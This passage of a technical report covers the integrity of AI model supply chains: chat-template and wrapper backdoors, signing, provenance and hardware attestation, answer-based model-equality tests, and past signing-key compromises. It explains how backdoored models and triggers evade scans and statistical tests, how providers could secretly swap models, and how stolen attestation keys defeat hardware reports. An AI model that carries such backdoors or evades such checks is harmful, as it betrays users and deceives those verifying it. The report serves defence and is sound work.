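A chat template is a small program that runs every time a user sends a message. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, the attacker adds fewer than ten lines that insert a hidden instruction when a trigger phrase appears. Across 18 models, the trigger lowered average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, while accuracy without it did not measurably change. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the altered files.

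A GGUF file stores the chat template alongside the weights, so a digest of the whole file covers both. Re-derivation may miss the template, however. Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors in their trial, because the quantization software writes local file paths into the metadata, which also holds the template. A rebuilder who did the same could confirm every weight in a file and still miss a malicious template. Liu and Tsai's manifest therefore includes *M*, and the rebuilder should compare the template with the one the developer signed.

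A model usually runs with a wrapper, which is code outside the model package that prepares the prompt and formats the answer. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes an attack split between a wrapper and its configuration file. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the configuration file contains a code computed from that marker with a secret key, along with a digest of the wrapper. When the program runs, the wrapper recomputes both values. If they match, it changes the model's answer before the user sees it, leaving the weights untouched. Someone who inspects the configuration file sees only two strings that look meaningless. In the experiments, the change was a harmless banner.

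On five recent models, the altered answer got through in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence, and in 75% to 82% when the defender signed the weights but not the wrapper and configuration. The drop should not be credited to signing, because a signature on the weights cannot stop a wrapper from running. The paper attributes rates below 100% to the way answers were displayed, parsed or filtered.

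The paper concludes that the attack is "prevented by construction" if the defender signs the whole bundle, including the wrapper and its configuration, and verifies it when the model runs. This is right for changes made after signing, but if the malicious wrapper was already in the bundle when it was signed, perhaps because an engineer copied it from a public demonstration, the signature will protect it like any other file.

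The paper also offers a check for wrappers that change often. It compares the running wrapper with a trusted digest and logs which version handled each request. Before hashing, it removes comments and extra spaces so that cosmetic edits do not make the check fail. Hashing the exact bytes is safer, because in a language such as Python the spaces at the start of a line determine which instructions belong to a condition.

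The model's developer cannot sign such a bundle, because the developer has never seen the company's wrapper or the adapter it chose. The company has to sign it, and then has its own signing key to protect. Its manifest should list the quantized weights, adapter, template, wrapper and configuration, along with any option that makes the serving software quantize at load time, since changing that option alone could activate a dormant adapter.

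## Attestation: signed claims about a model's origin and hardware reports of what is running

When a company signs its own bundle of weights, adapter and wrapper, the signature shows which files the company approved. It does not show where the weights came from or prove to an outsider that a particular machine has loaded them. Attestation addresses both points, but the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

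A provenance attestation is a signed statement about who made a model, how, and from what. A person or build system writes it once, when the model is finished. In remote attestation, a chip signs a report of the software and data that its machine has loaded, and it produces a new report each time someone asks for one.

### Who made the model, how, and from what

CoSAI gives provenance claims a standard form: someone produced model *X* by following process *P* on inputs *I*, according to identity *A*. If the company in the running example made its model by fine-tuning a published base model, *X* would be the digest of the finished model, *P* the training script, *I* the digests of the base model and the training data, and *A* the identity of the workflow that ran the script.

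The format comes from two specifications for ordinary software. In-toto defines the outer statement, as it does for OMS manifests. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a predicate for provenance, with fields for the build process, its parameters, its inputs and the platform that ran it. SLSA also grades the evidence by level. Level 1 requires a provenance record, level 2 requires a hosted build platform to sign it, and level 3 also requires the platform to keep its signing key out of reach of the build steps that users write. CoSAI suggests reducing a model's manifest to a root digest, so that an SLSA record can refer to all 35 files in the example with one value.

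Such records can stop some submission attackers. If an engineer slips backdoored files into the release folder, no training run produced those files, so no level 3 record exists for their digest, and a verifier who requires one will reject them. But if the engineer edits the training script or the data instead, the run produces a genuine record despite the tampering. An investigator can still use that record afterwards to see which script and data went into the run.

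CoSAI argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several parties, such as the system that makes the model and writes the claim, and the signing system. That is true only if the developer keeps these systems separate. If one machine trains the model, writes the claim and holds the key, an attacker needs to compromise only that machine.

A verifier can check *A*'s signature and compare the digests with the files, but must trust *A*'s claim that *P* applied to *I* gives *X*. For quantization, re-derivation can test that claim. Training is much harder to repeat because, as Spoczynski and Melara point out, it involves random processes and depends on the hardware. Few customers could afford to retrain a 70-billion-parameter model anyway.

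C2PA, a standard better known for recording the origin of photographs and videos, can also be used for models. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a signed record that lists a fine-tuned model's base model and dataset as ingredients. The developer can add an attestation of the software and device that created the model, which gives the verifier some evidence about *P* beyond *A*'s own claim.

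### A chain of records from the training data to the answer

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of up to five signed records, each containing the hash of the one before. It is one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet and accepts drafts from anyone. The draft is not a standard, and it expires on 2 October 2026.

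| Record | Main contents | What the verifier takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Merkle root over the digests of all documents, and the result of screening for poison | The developer trained on these documents and no others |
| Weights | Digest of the weights | Training on that data produced these weights |
| Quantization (optional) | Digests before and after, and the rounding error in each layer | The errors come from honest rounding |
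| Deployment | Digest of the deployed weights, the public key for signing answers, and a hardware report | The hardware report covers the weights |
| Answer | Digests of the prompt, the answer and the weights, with a time and a number used once | The software that holds the key entered the true digest |

The Merkle tree lets a developer prove that a document was in the training data without revealing the rest. It doesn't let them prove that a document was absent, which is what ruling out poisoning requires. A developer who trained on 250 poisoned documents could leave them out of the tree and still produce a valid record. The draft's sample record lists zero suspicious documents found by screening, but that number is also only the signer's claim.

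For quantized models, the draft recommends rejecting files whose rounding errors exceed a threshold. Liu and Tsai note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a small targeted edit can stay below it. The draft also doesn't require the calibration input, and it identifies the quantization program only by its hash, which isn't enough to recreate an equivalent build on another type of machine.

The last record is unusual because it accompanies every answer the model gives. The customer verifies the signature and checks that the time is within 300 seconds and that the number has not appeared before. Sharif makes it optional to compare the digest of the weights with the digests of known models. A customer who skips that comparison learns only that one of the provider's keys signed the answer.

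Even the full check doesn't expose a dishonest provider, because the provider's own software fills in the digest and could enter the advertised model's digest while running a cheaper model. The hardware report in the deployment record is meant to rule this out, so the value of the whole chain depends on that report.

### How a machine proves what it has loaded

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the administrator's software. On servers, it is usually a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can also be part of the TEE, so a language model can run inside it.

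Suppose the company rents a serving machine and wants to know what is running on it. The check has five steps:

1. As the virtual machine starts, it and the processor record digests of the software they load. These digests are called measurements. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* lists the bootloader, the kernel, the drivers and the inference server among the measured parts, so a change to any of them changes the measurements.
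2. The company's verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, that it has never used before.
3. The processor puts the measurements and the nonce into a report and signs it with a key held in the chip. The GPU supplies signed evidence about itself.
4. The verifier checks both signatures and follows the certificates from each chip's key up to the maker's root certificate. It also checks that the maker has not revoked any of them.
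5. The verifier compares the measurements with its reference values, the digests it expects to find.

Write the processor's report as *R* = (*m*, *n*, *d*), where *m* stands for the measurements, *n* for the nonce and *d* for extra data chosen by the software inside. With *pk* as the chip's public key and σ as its signature, the verifier accepts the report if

- Verify(*pk*, *R*, σ) = 1,
- valid certificates connect *pk* to the maker's root,
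- *n* is the number the verifier has just sent, and
- *m* is in the set of reference values.

The nonce prevents an attacker from replaying a report made before the machine was compromised. The extra data *d* prevents the attacker from forwarding the verifier's request to an approved machine and passing off that machine's report as their own. The software inside the TEE generates a temporary key pair and puts the public key, or its digest, in *d*. The verifier encrypts everything it sends afterwards with that public key, so only the machine that produced the report can read it.

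An attacker who controls the machine can forge a log entry claiming that the load-time check succeeded, but cannot forge the hardware report, because its signing key never leaves the chip. The attacker can still exploit a flaw in the approved serving software after it starts, and the report's measurements would not change because they describe the software at launch.

The result also depends on who sets the reference values (discussed in a later section). NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives that job to the model provider.

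Running a model in a TEE slows a busy server only slightly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran Llama 3 8B on a single H100 GPU with and without a TEE. With one request at a time, the TEE reduced throughput from 117 tokens per second to 99, or about 15%. With 64 requests at once, throughput fell from 971 to 943, or 2.9%, although the wait for the first token grew by 16%. A larger model spread over several GPUs might behave differently.

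### Why the weights need a place in the report

A report can be accurate and still contain no information about the model, because the serving software reads the weights from disk after the virtual machine has started and the start-up measurements are complete. If an attacker replaces the 30 weight files, the kernel, drivers and serving software stay the same, so *m* does not change.

Putting the weights inside the measured image would require the company to build a new image of more than 140 GB for every model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in TEEs, describes a more flexible method. It computes a Merkle tree over the disk image that holds the model and puts the 32-byte root on the kernel's command line, the list of settings the kernel receives when it starts. The start-up measurements include the command line, so the root becomes part of *m* before the machine reads any weights.

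A part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity stops the machine from loading other files, which the root alone would not do. It checks every 4-kilobyte block against the root as the serving software reads it, and the read fails if the block doesn't match. The report also includes a measurement of the kernel, so the verifier knows that the check was in place. Checking each block as it is read also closes the time-of-check gap, because the serving software receives only blocks that have passed.

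Tinfoil reports that the tree adds about 0.8% to the image size, or roughly 1.1 GB for the example model. Preparing a 183 GB model took four minutes. The check made loading from a fast disk take about 80% longer, but this affects only start-up. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer protects them, and their safety depends on the TEE's isolation.

These are the vendor's own measurements, but for public models anyone can check the central claim by downloading the same version from Hugging Face, running Tinfoil's open-source tool and comparing the resulting root with the one in the report. For a private model, customers can confirm only that the root hasn't changed since they last checked.

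NVIDIA's guidance lets the confidential machine fetch encrypted weights after it has started, which keeps the host from reading them. But someone with the encryption key could use it to encrypt a backdoored model, and the start-up measurements would not change. Even with encryption, the company needs either a digest of the weights in the report or measured software that checks a signed manifest against a key the report also covers.

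The table assumes that the company has done this and that it refuses any model that fails the check.

| Attacker | Does a provenance attestation stop the attack? | Does remote attestation covering the weights stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage attacker | Yes, if the machine compares digests when it loads the model | Yes |
| Machine attacker | No | Yes, unless they exploit approved software or have physical access |
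| Submission attacker | Only if they swap the files after training | No, because the company will expect the backdoored model's digest |
| Key attacker | Only if another key signs the attestations | No, once the company accepts the new release |
| Root attacker | No | No |

### Weight Custody Manifests

Much recent work on attestation protects the secrecy of weights. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is an open specification that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released as a developer preview in September 2026. It is for developers who let customers run a valuable model on the customers' own machines. "WCM protects the model from the customer", an OPAQUE executive said, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

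The developer delivers the weights encrypted, with a manifest that identifies them and lists the approved measurements of the serving software. The manifest is signed by the developer and by the custodian, who runs the service that holds the decryption key. When a serving machine requests the key, the service sends a single-use challenge. It then checks the CPU's evidence, and the GPU's if the manifest requires it, and compares the measurements with the list. If everything matches, the service encrypts the key so that only that machine can read it. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article by the same OPAQUE executive, adds that the machine must renew its permission regularly, and must stop serving and erase the key if the permission lapses.

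NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar arrangement. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires fresh evidence about the CPU, GPU, software image and firmware before the key service releases anything.

These systems prevent unapproved software from getting the approved model, but they do little to stop someone from replacing it. A machine attacker with a backdoored copy does not need the decryption key, because the copy can be unencrypted. The key service would receive no request, and the assistant would appear to customers to work. Customers could detect the replacement only by requiring a report that covers the weights before they sent any prompts.

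WCM helps against replacement in two indirect ways. If the model is unpublished, an attacker who cannot decrypt it cannot fine-tune it into a convincing copy. The manifest can also link to an OMS signature, which ties the encrypted weights to the developer's signed release.

The public evidence for WCM is still limited. The Agentic AI Foundation article demonstrates a service that releases the key for an approved measurement and refuses it for an altered one, but the demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and involves no weights. The public test suite passes all 91 of its checks without verifying any GPU evidence. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, which would be a better test if others could repeat it. Approved software can also leak weights, because if the developer approves a serving program with a function for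 exporting them, the program will still have that function inside the TEE.

### The customer who never sees the files

A customer of a hosted model sends prompts to the provider's API and gets text back. The customer has no model files to hash, so only the provider can apply manifests, pins and load-time checks. A provenance attestation doesn't solve this, because it can describe the advertised model correctly while the provider runs another one.

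Remote attestation could solve this problem if the customer's software checks the report, the report covers the weights, and the prompts travel over a connection tied to the same report. Without the last condition, a provider could show a report from one machine and answer prompts from another.

Most commercial interest is in privacy. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the AI company Cohere now uses confidential computing to hide customers' data from itself and from cloud providers. Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or export data. A customer worried about model replacement would also need to know whether the attestation report includes a digest of the weights.

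The common formats are also at an early stage. An IETF draft defines a signed receipt for each answer, linked to a hardware report, but leaves GPU attestation out of scope. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes standard fields for the integrity of a model's parameters and the origin of its training data. In a press release, OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a format that combines hardware reports with SLSA provenance in a single record, but gave no evidence of how well it works.

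### Comparing the answers instead

Customers whose provider offers no such report can only examine the model's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test of whether answers from the API and answers from a trusted copy of the model could have come from the same distribution.

Their best test compares answers to the same prompt word by word, or more exactly token by token. Let *k*(*y*, *y′*) be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the two models, a version of a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

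*D* = (average *k* for two trusted answers) + (average *k* for two API answers) − 2 × (average *k* for one of each).

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the API. If an answer from the trusted copy and an answer from the API agree at only 9 positions on average, then *D* = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets come from the same model, all three averages should be about 12 and *D* about 0. The tester can estimate how large a *D* could arise by chance by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recomputing *D* each time.

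With 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia and an average of 10 answers to each, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. When the tester could see only characters, not tokens, the test still detected nearly every swap between different models. The exceptions were within the Llama family. For example, the test had a power of 75% when distinguishing Llama 3.1 8B from the 70B version.

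Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 endpoints as different from the weights that Meta had published. At a 1% false alarm rate, chance alone would produce about 0.3 flags. A flag doesn't mean fraud, since quantization or a mistake in the settings would also produce one. But some differences were large. One provider's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The paper discloses that Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

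Cai and colleagues assumed that a provider wants to save money by serving a smaller or quantized model. They asked how the provider could avoid detection and tried several tests against it.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the original's writing | 48.7% to 51.7% correct against 8-bit copies, no better than guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | It usually gives its family, but seldom its size or precision, and a hidden instruction can change the answer |
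| Compare benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on the MMLU test, and its 8-bit copy 77.84% |
| Compare answers exactly, with randomness switched off | APIs and local copies never matched exactly over 100 prompts |
| Apply the MMD test | Power fell to about the false alarm rate of 5% when a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit copy |
| Compare the probability of each token | The strongest signal, but it varies with hardware and software, and many providers do not reveal it fully |

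The mixing result is the most damaging because mixing takes the provider so little effort. A provider can also recognise likely test prompts, such as benchmark questions, and send only those to the genuine model.

Later tests are better at catching mixtures of different models. *DiFR* (2025) describes one by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer to each prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy. If the models are the same, the API answers' ranks among the local answers should be spread evenly. *API-TAIL* (2026) needs only text. Its developers tested it on 26 honest endpoints and six substitute models, using 143,955 answers in all. When a provider secretly answered 10% of requests with a different model, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false alarm rate on the honest endpoints never exceeded 6.9%. These substitutes were distinct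 models, so the result does not overturn what Cai and colleagues found for quantized copies.

### Why a trigger escapes these tests

A cheaper model gives slightly different answers to almost everything, so any prompt provides a little evidence. A backdoored model may differ from the original only when the trigger appears. If a fraction *ε* of possible test prompts contains the trigger, the chance that a test with *m* different prompts includes at least one is

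1 − (1 − *ε*)^*m*.

Even if one prompt in a million contained the trigger by accident, a test with 25 prompts would have a 0.0025% chance of including it, and a test with 10,000 prompts a 1% chance. Collecting more answers to the same prompts doesn't change these chances. For a secret phrase of several tokens, *ε* is practically zero, so a model with a perfect backdoor would pass every test in the last section as often as the original model does.

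An attacker who retrains a whole model carelessly may change its ordinary answers enough for a tester to notice. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples and detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps. They could detect it on Wikipedia text even when the training examples were computer code. But a careful attacker can keep adjusting the model until it passes the test, and Tanveer's backdoored Phi-2 suggests how little the ordinary answers need to change. Gao and colleagues' main experiments did not include a backdoor with a trigger, so their 77.4% is not a detection rate for one.

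Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When the model ran inside a coding tool and its input contained the trigger, it leaked the project's credentials.

### Attacks on the hardware itself

Remote attestation assumes the signing key stays inside the chip. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that undermined either this assumption or the chip's isolation. For all three, the attacker needed control of the server's ordinary software and physical access to attach a device to its memory.

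| Attack | Systems affected | Approximate cost of the equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Recovered an attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | $50 | Broke the isolation of protected memory and undermined AMD's attestation |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD systems with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Recovered attestation keys and undermined attestation for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs |

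SGX and SEV-SNP are TEE technologies from Intel and AMD, respectively. Both companies responded that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That is a fair description, but many customers understand the promise that even the operator cannot interfere as covering such attacks.

An attacker who steals an attestation key can sign a report containing any measurements and any Merkle root, then run a backdoored model on an ordinary computer. The report's signature and certificates will still be valid. Help Net Security made the same point about WCM in September 2026, noting that a valid signature does not show whether the key is authorised or was extracted by an attacker. OPAQUE refers its users to research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

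How much this matters depends on the attacker. Someone who has broken into the serving machine over the network, without physical access, still faces the hardware's full protection. A report gives much weaker evidence to a customer who suspects the hosting provider itself, because the provider owns its servers or rents them from someone who does. WCM has the same problem with the roles reversed, because the customer it is meant to restrain has the machine on their own premises.

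The maker can revoke a chip's certificate once it learns that someone has extracted the key, but the attacker has a strong incentive to hide this. Until then, a company can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from particular chips in data centres whose physical security it trusts. The standard certificate does not give a chip's location, so the company needs the data centre's operator to confirm which chips are there.

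## How attackers come to control a signature: the recorded cases

Extracting a key from an attestation chip takes physical access to the server. Attackers in the best-documented cases obtained valid signatures by easier means, and none of those described here had to break the cryptography. They fall into six classes:

- The attacker steals a signing key and uses it elsewhere.
- The owner publishes or shares the key by mistake.
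- The attacker alters the product before the owner signs it.
- The attacker breaks into a certificate authority and issues certificates in other people's names.
- A person with genuine authority to sign turns out to be the attacker.
- The attacker takes over the automated account or workflow that publishes releases.

Most of the cases concern ordinary software or login systems, because hardly any models carried signatures before 2025. The attackers' methods would work just as well on a signed manifest of model weights.

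### Stolen keys: Stuxnet and Storm-0558

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The Windows drivers it installed, which run with very high privileges, carried valid signatures from Realtek and later JMicron, two Taiwanese hardware makers that had nothing to do with the worm. The certificate authority VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate in July 2010, a month after a Belarusian antivirus firm reported the worm. Within days, researchers found a new driver signed with JMicron's key, which the revocation did not affect. How the attackers stole the keys has never become public.

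Microsoft lost a key used for a different purpose, signing authentication tokens. An online service issues a token, a short signed statement of who the user is, when someone logs in. A mail server verifies the token's signature much as a serving machine verifies a manifest. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used the 2016 key to sign its own tokens. The group, which investigators linked to China, got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The most detailed account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel.

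The key still worked in 2023, although Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced keys for consumer accounts by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a replacement contributed to a major outage. Staff received no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, but the enterprise mail system accepted it because Microsoft had begun to list consumer and enterprise keys in one place without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart.

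A model developer could make the same mistake. If its serving machines accept any of the company's current keys, an attacker who steals the key for its desktop apps can use it to sign a model.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written their own alert for unusual patterns in a mailbox-access log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. The alert had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the staff investigated. By then the group had been reading some mailboxes for weeks, and its access lasted at least six weeks in all. It may have begun earlier than the records show, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days.

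Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider who copied the key when it was made and an adversary with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had most probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that Windows saves when it crashes. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it corrected the announcement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

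That last finding matters because a digest pin protects its user only if the pinned release predates the theft, and Microsoft could not have said when the theft happened.

### PKfail: a test key in finished products

Secure Boot is a feature of PC firmware (the software built into the main board) that lets only signed programs start the machine. Its root of trust is the Platform Key, which the device maker is supposed to generate. The firmware supplier AMI gave manufacturers code that included a test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", but many of them shipped devices with that key.

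In July 2024 the security company Binarly reported that the private half of one such key had leaked through a public code repository, in a file protected by a four-character password. Almost 900 device models used untrusted test keys, and the oldest affected firmware dated from 2012. Someone with the leaked key and administrator access to an affected machine could change the list of keys the machine accepts, which makes them a root attacker.

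Binarly had found an exposure, not an attack, but the same mistake would be easy to make with models. A tutorial for a serving program might include a sample configuration with an example public key, and also give the matching private key. A company that copies the configuration and forgets to remove the example key will accept models signed by anyone who has read the tutorial.

### SolarWinds and xz: genuine signatures on altered software

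The attackers who compromised SolarWinds, an American software company, did not need its signing key. They installed a program on the server that compiled Orion, the company's network-monitoring product. When a build began, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor. It restored the original after the build, so a reviewer reading the company's source code would not have found the backdoor. SolarWinds then signed the result as it signed every release.

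Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version, though the attackers broke further into only a small fraction of them. The signed updates went out from March 2020. FireEye, a security company that was also a customer, discovered the backdoor that December while investigating a theft of its own tools. An early clue was a second phone registered for an employee's login.

The same attack would be simpler in the running example. The SolarWinds attackers had to write source code that compiled without warnings and restore the original file in time. An attacker who reaches the release folder only has to replace the 30 weight files with others of the same size before the signing job starts, and no engineer can tell what has changed by reading the weights.

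The attacker who put a backdoor in xz, a compression library used across Linux, was entitled to publish its releases. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, became a maintainer, and released two backdoored versions in February and March 2024, signing both with their own key. The signatures correctly showed that the named maintainer had approved the files.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because remote logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than they should have. By then, five weeks after the first malicious release, the backdoor had reached mainly the test versions of Linux distributions. Part of the malicious code was in the release archive but not in the public source repository, so comparing the two could also have exposed it.

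### DigiNotar: false certificates from a real authority

In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Browsers trusted DigiNotar, so anyone holding the Google certificate could pose as Google and read the traffic of people logging in to Gmail. Browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, received that certificate.

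DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed the one for Google and told nobody outside the company. In late August an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a warning in the Chrome browser. Chrome showed the warning because Google had given it a built-in list, called a pin, of the authorities that could certify Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Other browsers gave no warning. Their makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company went bankrupt in September.

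An attacker who broke into the certificate authority or identity provider used for keyless model signing could likewise obtain a certificate in a developer's name. This would not affect a company that had pinned the developer's public key.

### LiteLLM: an automated account and an exposed token

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use many language models through one interface. Its compromise in March 2026 began with the security scanner Trivy. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how a group known as TeamPCP used Trivy's automated "aqua-bot" account to publish a poisoned version of the scanner on 19 March. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, and this exposed the token LiteLLM used to upload releases to PyPI.

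Five days later the attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions, 13 minutes apart. The code collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed it. According to Integrity360, researchers at FutureSearch discovered the malware because a mistake in the second version made it start copies of itself until their system crashed.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people downloaded the LiteLLM releases more than 119,000 times before PyPI blocked them, 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload and following 13 reports from users. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the same period, so nearly half of all installations must have taken the newest version automatically. The rest presumably asked for an older one. LiteLLM's own Docker image was unaffected because its list of components fixed their versions, according to a notice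 reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*.

An opinion piece in Business Today warns that someone who compromises a hospital supplier's release pipeline could replace a diagnostic model at 200 sites "while emitting valid signatures", and says this is precisely how the LiteLLM attack worked. The warning is sound, but LiteLLM is the wrong example because the attackers used an upload token, which gives permission to publish but does not produce a signature. LiteLLM adopted PyPI's signed publishing process only after the attack, so the lack of a signature would not have alerted its users.

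### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Other attackers did get the signatures. PyPI and npm, the main JavaScript package repository, both offer trusted publishing, in which an automated workflow publishes packages with a short-lived login token. These releases can carry signed provenance. As with keyless signing, there is no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who controls what runs in the workflow can publish under its identity.

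One of the first such attacks hit Ultralytics, a popular AI library for image recognition. In December 2024 attackers published four malicious versions of it to mine cryptocurrency on users' machines. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that the first two came through the project's own GitHub workflow. The attackers had tampered with the workflow's cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. Socket notes that both of these versions had signed provenance. By the times in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first stayed up for about 12 hours, and the workflow's next release, also malicious, came three and a half hours after the first was removed.

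The attackers uploaded the last two versions with an old token that the project had never revoked. Because these versions had no attestations, investigators could tell that the attackers had changed their method. The attestations on the first two versions showed that the malicious code had entered through the source or the build, which shortened the search. None of this protected users at the time, because their installation tools did not check attestations.

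The attack on TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, repeated this on a larger scale on 11 May 2026. SLSA (2026), the project behind the provenance standard, describes three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a code change from outside the project. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges.
2. That code poisoned a cache, which the release workflow later loaded.
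3. When the release workflow ran, the attacker's code read its login token from the machine's memory and published packages directly to npm.

An attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malicious versions contained a worm that stole credentials and spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI developer Mistral AI. The attestations on the TanStack packages listed the correct repository, workflow and main branch, so a user who had pinned all three would still have accepted every package.

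Several news reports said the packages met SLSA's level 3. The SLSA project replies that npm's attestations reach only level 2, because level 3 requires that no build can tamper with another's cache or reach the platform's signing secrets. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the written requirements rule out the steps this attack used. The project admits that even level 3 gives no protection against malicious source code. One visible sign of trouble was that both workflow runs that published packages had ended in failure, because a test caught a problem after the token had been stolen.

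Three weeks later, on 1 June, more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages appeared with another credential-stealing worm and valid provenance. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* attributes this to a compromised maintainer account, which the attacker used to add a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches. The protected main branch did not change. A stricter pin should have helped here, since a verifier that accepted only releases from the main branch would have had reason to reject the packages. The CyberSec Guru, a less established source, describes another npm package published through a hijacked workflow in 2026, also with valid provenance.

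### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Case | What the attacker controlled | Affected | Duration | Who noticed, and by what sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2010 | Realtek's and JMicron's signing keys | About 100,000 machines | 5 months from first known Realtek signature to discovery | Antivirus firm, examining a computer that kept restarting |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | A Microsoft key for login tokens | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | At least 6 weeks | State Department, from mailbox logs |
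| PKfail, 2024 | No known attacker; a root key was exposed | Almost 900 device models | Up to 12 years | Binarly, from a leaked key and firmware scans |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The build server | Up to 18,000 customers | About 9 months | FireEye, after an unexpected phone registration |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | A certificate authority | About 300,000 internet addresses | About 7 weeks for the Google certificate | A user, from a browser warning caused by a pin |
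| xz, 2024 | A maintainer's own authority | Mainly test versions of Linux | 5 weeks | A user, from slow logins |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | An upload token, through a captured automated account | Over 119,000 downloads | 2 hours 32 minutes | Researchers, from a crash |
| Ultralytics, 2024 (first two versions) | The release workflow | No reliable count | About 12 hours and 1 hour | A user, who saw that the package differed from the source |
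| TanStack, 2026 | The release workflow's login token | 84 versions of 42 packages | 20 minutes to discovery | An outside researcher |

The TanStack discovery time is from heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. In most of these cases, an outsider noticed the problem before the organisation responsible for the key or the release did. DigiNotar discovered its own intrusion but did not disclose it. DigiNotar's was also the only case in which a cryptographic check exposed the attack. The false certificate had a valid signature but failed a pin check.

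In the other cases, people noticed side effects such as a crash, a slow login or a strange log entry. Backdoored weights would produce few of these, because they contain no program that opens network connections and the altered model uses no more processor time than the original. The attacks that ended within hours were also the crudest. Their malware tried to steal credentials or mine cryptocurrency on every machine that installed it, and it was distributed through public repositories that security companies watch closely. The SolarWinds attackers chose a few victims and stayed hidden for most of a year. A model that misbehaves only on a secret trigger is much closer to the SolarWinds attack, so a company should not expect to learn of it within 20 minutes.

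### How often attackers abuse certificates

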